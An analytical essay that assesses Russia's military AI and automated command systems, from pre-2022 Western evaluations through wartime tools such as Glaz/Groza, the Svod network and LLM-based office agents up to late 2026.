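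The London institute Chatham House reported that American researchers published 58 times as many papers on machine learning as Russian researchers did between 2010 and 2018. Russia's civilian technology sector relied heavily on semiconductor equipment from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, Nadibaidze (2022) cited a survey in which 53 per cent of Russian IT students wanted to leave the country.

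These shortages directly affect command speed because an automated command system has to reach headquarters, vehicles and batteries across the army, and each needs computers, radios and people who can maintain the software. A country can build an impressive prototype with a few good engineers and a stock of imported chips, but it cannot equip a whole army with them.

### The confident reading

Roger McDermott, who wrote on the Russian military for the Jamestown Foundation, was much more impressed. He argued in *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control*, published in Eurasia Daily Monitor in 2019, that a newly announced system put Russian automated command beyond anything NATO militaries had. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, carried the claim and reported that Russian field commanders could now make decisions faster than a potential adversary. The claim was based on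 a Russian Defence Ministry announcement, which is poor evidence for a comparison with NATO.

In a later study for the Jamestown Foundation, McDermott wrote that "a revolution has occurred" in Russian military decision-making. He had good evidence of reorganisation, since the armed forces had cut layers of command and set up the NDMC. For the speed of the new equipment, he relied largely on figures from a Russian article about ESU TZ, the tactical system. According to the article, the system would cut the command cycle to a third. Collecting and mapping data would take up to ten minutes, making a decision and drawing it on the map sixty, and giving subordinates their tasks five, so the decision stage could still take 60 of the 75 minutes.

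McDermott's own caveats weaken the case for a revolution. Only part of the force had automated equipment, and the NDMC would probably not be fully connected to lower command centres until 2027. Russia's earlier operations in Ukraine had shown little sign of network-centric methods. In Syria the military had experimented with them in only a small fraction of its operations, and most of its weapons there were unguided. McDermott showed convincingly that the Russian command system had changed a great deal since 2008, but not that it was faster than NATO's.

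### The cautious reading

Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, September 2021) took a position between dismissal and alarm. Its chapter on AI describes the Russian approach as pragmatic, with AI improving methods the military already used. It puts particular weight on disrupting the enemy's command, an area in which Russia already had strong electronic warfare capabilities.

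The leading example was Bylina, an automated system for managing electronic warfare. According to Russian news reports, it identifies radios, radars and satellite links, chooses which to jam and with which stations, and sends the orders. Experts quoted in Izvestia thought it could make electronic warfare 40 to 50 per cent more efficient. If it worked as described, it would speed up Russian decisions and slow the enemy's, so Chatham House had reason to warn against discounting Russia. But the chapter also cites experts who doubted that Russia could develop modern AI algorithms and expected no sudden improvement.

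Outsiders could check claims about unmanned vehicles more easily, because some had been in combat. People still operated all of these vehicles remotely, apart from experimental prototypes. The Uran-9, a small robotic tank that the Russian military sent to Syria in 2018, repeatedly lost communications and could not fire effectively on the move. Nadibaidze concluded that Russia was better at automation and remote control than at machine learning. She also noticed that Russian officials contradicted each other. Russian diplomats said at the United Nations that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Shoigu declared in 2021 that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight on their own.

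### After the invasion

On 2 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, CNA (2022) wrote that any Russian operation there could draw on a "burgeoning set of autonomous capabilities", including for reconnaissance, fire, and command and control. In September, researchers from the 2021 project published *A Year's Reflection*, a short retrospective giving their own judgement without citations.

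Open sources had not revealed any use of AI or machine learning by the Russian military in Ukraine. Edmonds and colleagues cautioned that AI is hard to spot. A photograph can show a drone's camera and engine, but not the software in a command post. Russia could therefore have been using AI undetected, but the open-source evidence did not support the pre-war emphasis on AI for decisions and data analysis.

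Russia had more success with the older idea of connecting reconnaissance to fire. Its forces used drones to find targets for artillery and missiles "with some effectiveness". But Ukrainian defences destroyed many of the drones, which left gaps in coverage, and Russia had too few long-range combat drones. It appeared to be turning to Iran for more. Both armies also used large numbers of commercial drones, such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic. Volunteers, rather than the ministry's centralised programmes, supplied many of these and trained the operators.

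The authors thought the war had confirmed their doubts about Russia's technological base. In 2021 they had expected no breakthroughs and saw little chance of Russia matching the American or Chinese civilian AI sectors in the medium term. Now that sanctions had cut off hardware and software and specialists were leaving faster, they called the outlook "bleak".

The 2021 report expected Russia to benefit somewhat from cooperation with technologically advanced countries. But by September 2022 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Samsung had withdrawn from their partnerships with Russia, and Huawei had sharply reduced its joint research for fear of secondary sanctions. The analysts still thought China might supply some of what Russia had lost.

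The reflection does not mention the NDMC, Akatsiya-M or the comparison with JADC2, so it leaves open whether the command systems described in 2021 were making Russian headquarters any faster in a real war.

Russian officials and military professionals were still interested in AI after the invasion. A 2022 special issue of CNA's newsletter *AI and Autonomy in Russia* translated Russian military articles on AI and future war written since the invasion. In August 2022 the Defence Ministry announced that it had created a department for AI in weapons development, to bring together research scattered across its institutes and suppliers. It had promised the department for December 2021.

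## What the war in Ukraine changed, 2022–2026

ESU TZ, the pre-war digital command system for Russia's ground units, reportedly went into production by 2018, according to a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It was meant to use secure radios, vehicle computers and data links to show each unit the battle as it happened, so that commanders could decide faster.

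In an August 2026 article for the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian military commentator Alexei Leonkov compared the idea to a computer strategy game. A commander would see both sides on a map, send a unit somewhere with a click, and check his soldiers' physical condition. Leonkov wrote that the project cost hundreds of millions of roubles and never became a working tool for the infantry. He blamed its complexity, because the army would have had to refit everything from armoured vehicles to radios.

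Bondar cites field reports of unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and little resistance to jamming. These faults would have made a full refit harder to justify. The first units to join such a network gain little from it and have to put up with its failures.

### Hiking maps and gaming chats

Soldiers filled the gap with civilian software. AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers and off-road drivers, gave them offline maps. They used it to mark targets and gun positions, plan routes and share coordinates. Discord, a chat service for video gamers, let drone crews stream live video to other units, pass on target data and coordinate attacks by voice. Both ran on devices the soldiers already had.

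Both AlpineQuest and Discord were vulnerable. In early 2025, a copy of AlpineQuest containing spyware spread through unofficial channels and sent out users' locations, contacts and files. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, accusing it of hosting extremist and illegal content. The ban disrupted the Russian army's improvised command network. According to Bondar, many units got round it and kept using Discord because they had nothing comparable.

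Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, wrote that in combat, including in Ukraine, people still made the decisions and soldiers largely operated systems designed decades earlier.

### From one system to many tools

Bondar's main argument is that the war turned the Defence Ministry away from a single ACS for the whole armed forces and towards narrow programs that each do one job at the front.

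The ministry had spent two decades preparing for the single system. It wrote standards for terminology, software and communications, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its command systems, but a complete ACS never reached tactical units. Bondar blames organisation more than technology, whereas CNA's analysts put more weight on the shortage of specialists and, after the invasion, on sanctions. The state institutes in charge build missiles and jamming equipment well but are poor at software. They still rely heavily on paper questionnaires to find out what users need, and several organisations share responsibility for the data without clear rules.

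Drones made the problem urgent. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of all fire missions and that Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day. The 80 per cent figure is a maximum and comes from the branch that flies the drones, but even a much lower share would change what commanders need from software. A drone crew can already see the target, so the delay comes from sending its position to someone who can fire. Crews also fly many types of drone over incompatible channels and compete for the same frequencies.

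In early 2025, Russian military scholars acknowledged that Russia's defense ministry had no full-scale system for managing drones. They put Russia one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which already had Delta, a digital map of the battlefield with tools for controlling drones. The scholars had no reason to flatter Ukraine, but they may have had a reason to stress the gap if they wanted money for a new system.

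### Glaz/Groza

Glaz/Groza, software that links drone crews to artillery, is the best-documented of the narrow tools. Its developer is unknown. It seems to date from 2023. Pilot versions reached units in early 2024, and it was fairly widespread by August 2025.

Glaz runs on the drone operator's controller and turns the camera image into map coordinates. Groza runs on a laptop or tablet, shows the target on a map and calculates the firing data. A fire direction officer sends the data to the guns. When the first shell lands, the drone crew reports where it fell and the software updates the calculation. The Soviet reconnaissance-fire complex was meant to do the same thing, but with specialised reconnaissance equipment instead of a cheap commercial drone.

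Groza later gained tools for planning drone flights and reserving frequencies, because Russian units were regularly jamming their own drones. A companion program, ZOV Maps, is a Russian alternative to AlpineQuest.

Bondar writes that the software cut the time from detection to impact "from hours to just a few minutes". This is plausible because the software replaces spoken reports and manual work, which are slow and prone to error. But she doesn't name a unit or give the number of fire missions or the timings before and after the change. Her research as a whole draws on military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups. Many of these are connected with the engineers and volunteers who build such tools, who know the software well and have reason to praise it.

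The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* quotes an officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps as saying that his side once took at least twenty minutes to fire the first rounds after a position was reported. If Russian units started from a similar figure, a fall to five minutes would make them four times faster, compared with twenty-four times if they started from two hours. Either change matters against a vehicle that stops for fifteen minutes, but only the larger one fits the phrase "from hours".

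The army has added the tool to its training. The Mikhailovskaya artillery academy teaches it, as does Arkhangel, a drone school with a ten-day programme. Bondar thinks Russia's real strength is quickly spreading software that works, although its military often trails Ukraine in inventing it.

### The strike database

In mid-2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a single database of Ukrainian losses to drones. That August the ministry released a video of him inspecting a command post of the Centre grouping, one of Russia's six large force groupings in the war. Staff told him that the database was running and showed him software that automatically collected and analysed drone crews' reports.

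The database links each operator's footage to a personal number, so instructors can see whether a pilot is improving. The same footage trains AI models to recognise targets. Bondar considers the video probably part of a propaganda effort, but still useful for seeing what the military is working on. Her claim that the personal numbers leave no room for falsifying results seems too strong, because a number shows who filmed a strike but does not prove that the vehicle was in working order before it was hit.

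The records could save years of development if they are sound. Burenok and other Russian doubters had argued that AI lacked the examples needed to learn command. The war supplies daily examples for recognising a tank from the air, but far fewer for deciding where an army should attack.

### Pictures and paperwork

In its assessments of military AI, the Russian military rates software that analyses images, sound and other sensor data as more mature than software that processes text. On the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for technology proven in use, sensor-analysis software scores 6 to 9 and text-processing software scores 1 to 3. These are the military's own ratings, and a range of 6 to 9 covers everything from a working prototype to a system proven in combat.

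Developers of image recognition have plenty of data and can see from a strike whether the software was right. They can also build on Platform-GNS, the Russian aviation institutes' kit for training recognition software, which is free to defence companies and military institutions. Russian developers don't have to build their own models because they can download foreign ones, such as YOLO for images and Qwen or LLaMA for text, and sanctions are less effective against these downloads than against the chips that run them.

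Text matters more at higher headquarters. An analysis that Bondar cites found that drafting, presenting and approving documents takes over 55 per cent of commanders' time in planning and running a mission. Less than half is left for deciding and for coordinating the forces. Suppose the work takes 100 minutes:

now: 55 + 45 = 100 minutes

everything except paperwork twice as fast: 55 + 22.5 = 77.5 minutes

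only paperwork twice as fast: 27.5 + 45 = 72.5 minutes

Better image recognition could shorten only part of the 45 minutes. A brigade or army headquarters could therefore receive targets within minutes and still take hours to issue a plan. Russian AI is most mature for speeding up individual strikes and least mature for the slowest work above the tactical level. Software also cannot do all of that work, because a superior still has to read and approve the plan. The army could save some of the time by requiring fewer documents.

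The Russian military has since begun using text software in its offices. On 24 November 2026, Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital development, said that more than 1,400 people had used a system of AI agents for restricted documents the day before. Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel, reported that the system summarises long documents and compiles tables. Khomyakov (2026) adds in *AI, SVOD and Cybersecurity* that more than 2,000 users in over 35 central military bodies have a reference system based on a large language model, and that some agents draft regulations.

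A rating of TRL 1 to 3 no longer fits such office software. But the reference system serves central bodies, and searching regulations is very different from writing a division's orders during a battle. Shcherbinin reported user numbers but did not say how many hours the software saved.

### Svod, from announcement to all six groupings

Svod is a set of linked digital services that show soldiers and commanders what is happening around them. Belousov announced it in August 2025, with combat trials planned for September to November and wider use after that. Bondar could not tell whether it was a new design or a rearrangement of older projects such as ESU TZ.

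Its goal is more modest than that of ESU TZ. Leonkov writes that its engineers gave up on an ideal model and concentrated on connecting reconnaissance to weapons at squad, platoon and company level. The software combines satellite images, aerial photographs, drone video and intelligence reports. Vehicle crews receive tablets, so units can join without waiting for the army to replace all its equipment.

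C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies command and control, also described Svod as a tactical tool rather than an overarching command system. Based on the available reports, it thought the AI mainly filtered data and ranked targets.

The boldest claim came in July 2026, when Major General Konstantin Nechaev told Belousov that his troops had built an automated fire system on Svod in ten months, and that everyone in the units using it spoke of it only positively. Rossiyskaya Gazeta called Nechaev the commander of the whole Centre grouping, but according to Zvezda he commanded one formation within it, under Colonel General Valery Solodchuk. His claim therefore covers a smaller force than the newspaper implied. A general reporting to his minister is also unlikely to dwell on complaints, and the published accounts give no firing times.

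Shcherbinin was more careful in an interview with the newspaper Kommersant that November. Belousov had ordered the ministry to bring Svod into all six groupings by September 2026. Shcherbinin said it had done so and that each grouping used Svod's services "to some extent", which could mean that only a few battalions in a grouping used one service. He said the ministry still had to add users, extend Svod to more levels of command, and train instructors and users.

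He also said that Svod is not an automated system for controlling troops. It provides information and lets units exchange it, including target data, and both commanders and ordinary soldiers can use it. Nechaev's "automated" fire therefore probably depends on other software. Leonkov's article describes a likely candidate, Planshet-M-IR, a separate artillery control system that serves as the digital core of individual batteries while Svod supplies the wider picture. This would mean that Svod speeds up reporting and assessment, and another program prepares the fire.

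Shcherbinin also said that the ministry was introducing AI to analyse the situation and support command, and that some of it was in combat trials. The state news agency RIA Novosti described this as AI that "allows decisions to be made on the battlefield". According to Kommersant's summary of the interview, the software combines data from sensors, open sources and satellites into a constantly updated model of the situation. It then recommends what to strike or jam, and which weapon best suits the job in speed, range, accuracy and cost.

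This is an ambitious form of decision support. A commander who receives a target, a weapon and a price has little to do except agree or refuse. In 2023 Bendett noted that Defence Ministry officials always leave the final decision to a human commander, but he questioned whether people could still make the right one as the pace increased. The most useful fact about the trials would be how often commanders reject the software's advice, which Shcherbinin did not say.

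### Whether software is the real limit

On 1 October 2026 Colonel General Andrei Mordvichev, the commander of the Ground Forces, said that his troops were moving from developing separate weapons to a single system of reconnaissance, control and fire. According to RIA Novosti, he said that the conversion of the missile troops and artillery was nearing completion. An expert told Kommersant that the weak point of such a system could be the commanders on the spot, who have to decide quickly and pass on the order to fire.

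In *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, an article that appears to predate the 2022 invasion, Luzin already called communications and command the armed forces' Achilles' heel. Russia had by then installed a full range of command systems, but poorly trained officers, distrust between ranks and centralised decisions limited what those systems could achieve. When Russian peacekeepers left for Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, the command centre in Moscow directly managed even their journey from their base to the airfield.

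Luzin expected AI to make this worse. A unified network lets junior officers pass information and responsibility upwards until the centre has too much of both. Officers might also follow the machine's advice just to avoid blame, or ignore it because they think its designers know nothing about real combat.

The opposite hope is that software can make up for weak officers. United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, a Ukrainian summary of a Forbes analysis from January 2026, presents the system as a remedy for rigid command, slow decisions and a shortage of experienced junior officers after the army's rapid growth. A good map and a ranked list of targets would help an inexperienced lieutenant, but he would still need permission to act.

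The objection is weakest for Glaz/Groza, where a drone crew, a fire direction officer and a battery can complete a strike among themselves, and a short course may be enough to teach them the software. It is much stronger for anything that needs approval from above or the cooperation of several units, because the delay there comes from habits of command that the new programs do not change. Shcherbinin himself gave some support to the point about communications when he compared Svod with Delta. He named the speed and availability of communications among the main differences, along with the number and quality of data sources and the speed of processing. Lenta.ru, which reported the comparison, does not quote him as saying which side was ahead.

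### Faster strikes on both sides

Before the war, Russian writers argued for deciding faster than the enemy, and Ukraine has been getting faster too. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a Khartiia officer says that the unit once needed at least twenty minutes to open fire and now needs three to five with Delta. This is one officer's account, but the interval has a clear start and end, unlike the Russian figure. If Russian batteries also fire within a few minutes, both armies have become more dangerous to stationary targets, and neither has gained much of a speed advantage.

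Bondar told the same publication that "the faster your kill chain, the more likely you're to win", referring to the time between spotting a target and hitting it. She also said that Russia was developing an equivalent to Delta and that Ukraine kept an edge. In her CSIS paper, she credits the Russian tools with real battlefield value but does not claim they gave Russia a decisive advantage. She proposes judging Svod's success by whether Russian units visibly change how they fight, with shorter decision cycles and better coordination under jamming, rather than by another announcement.

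RIA Novosti quoted Shcherbinin as saying that AI has already become "a key factor" in achieving military advantage. He said in the same interview that both sides in Ukraine use AI to support combat decisions, and that the Ukrainians keep adding services to Delta.
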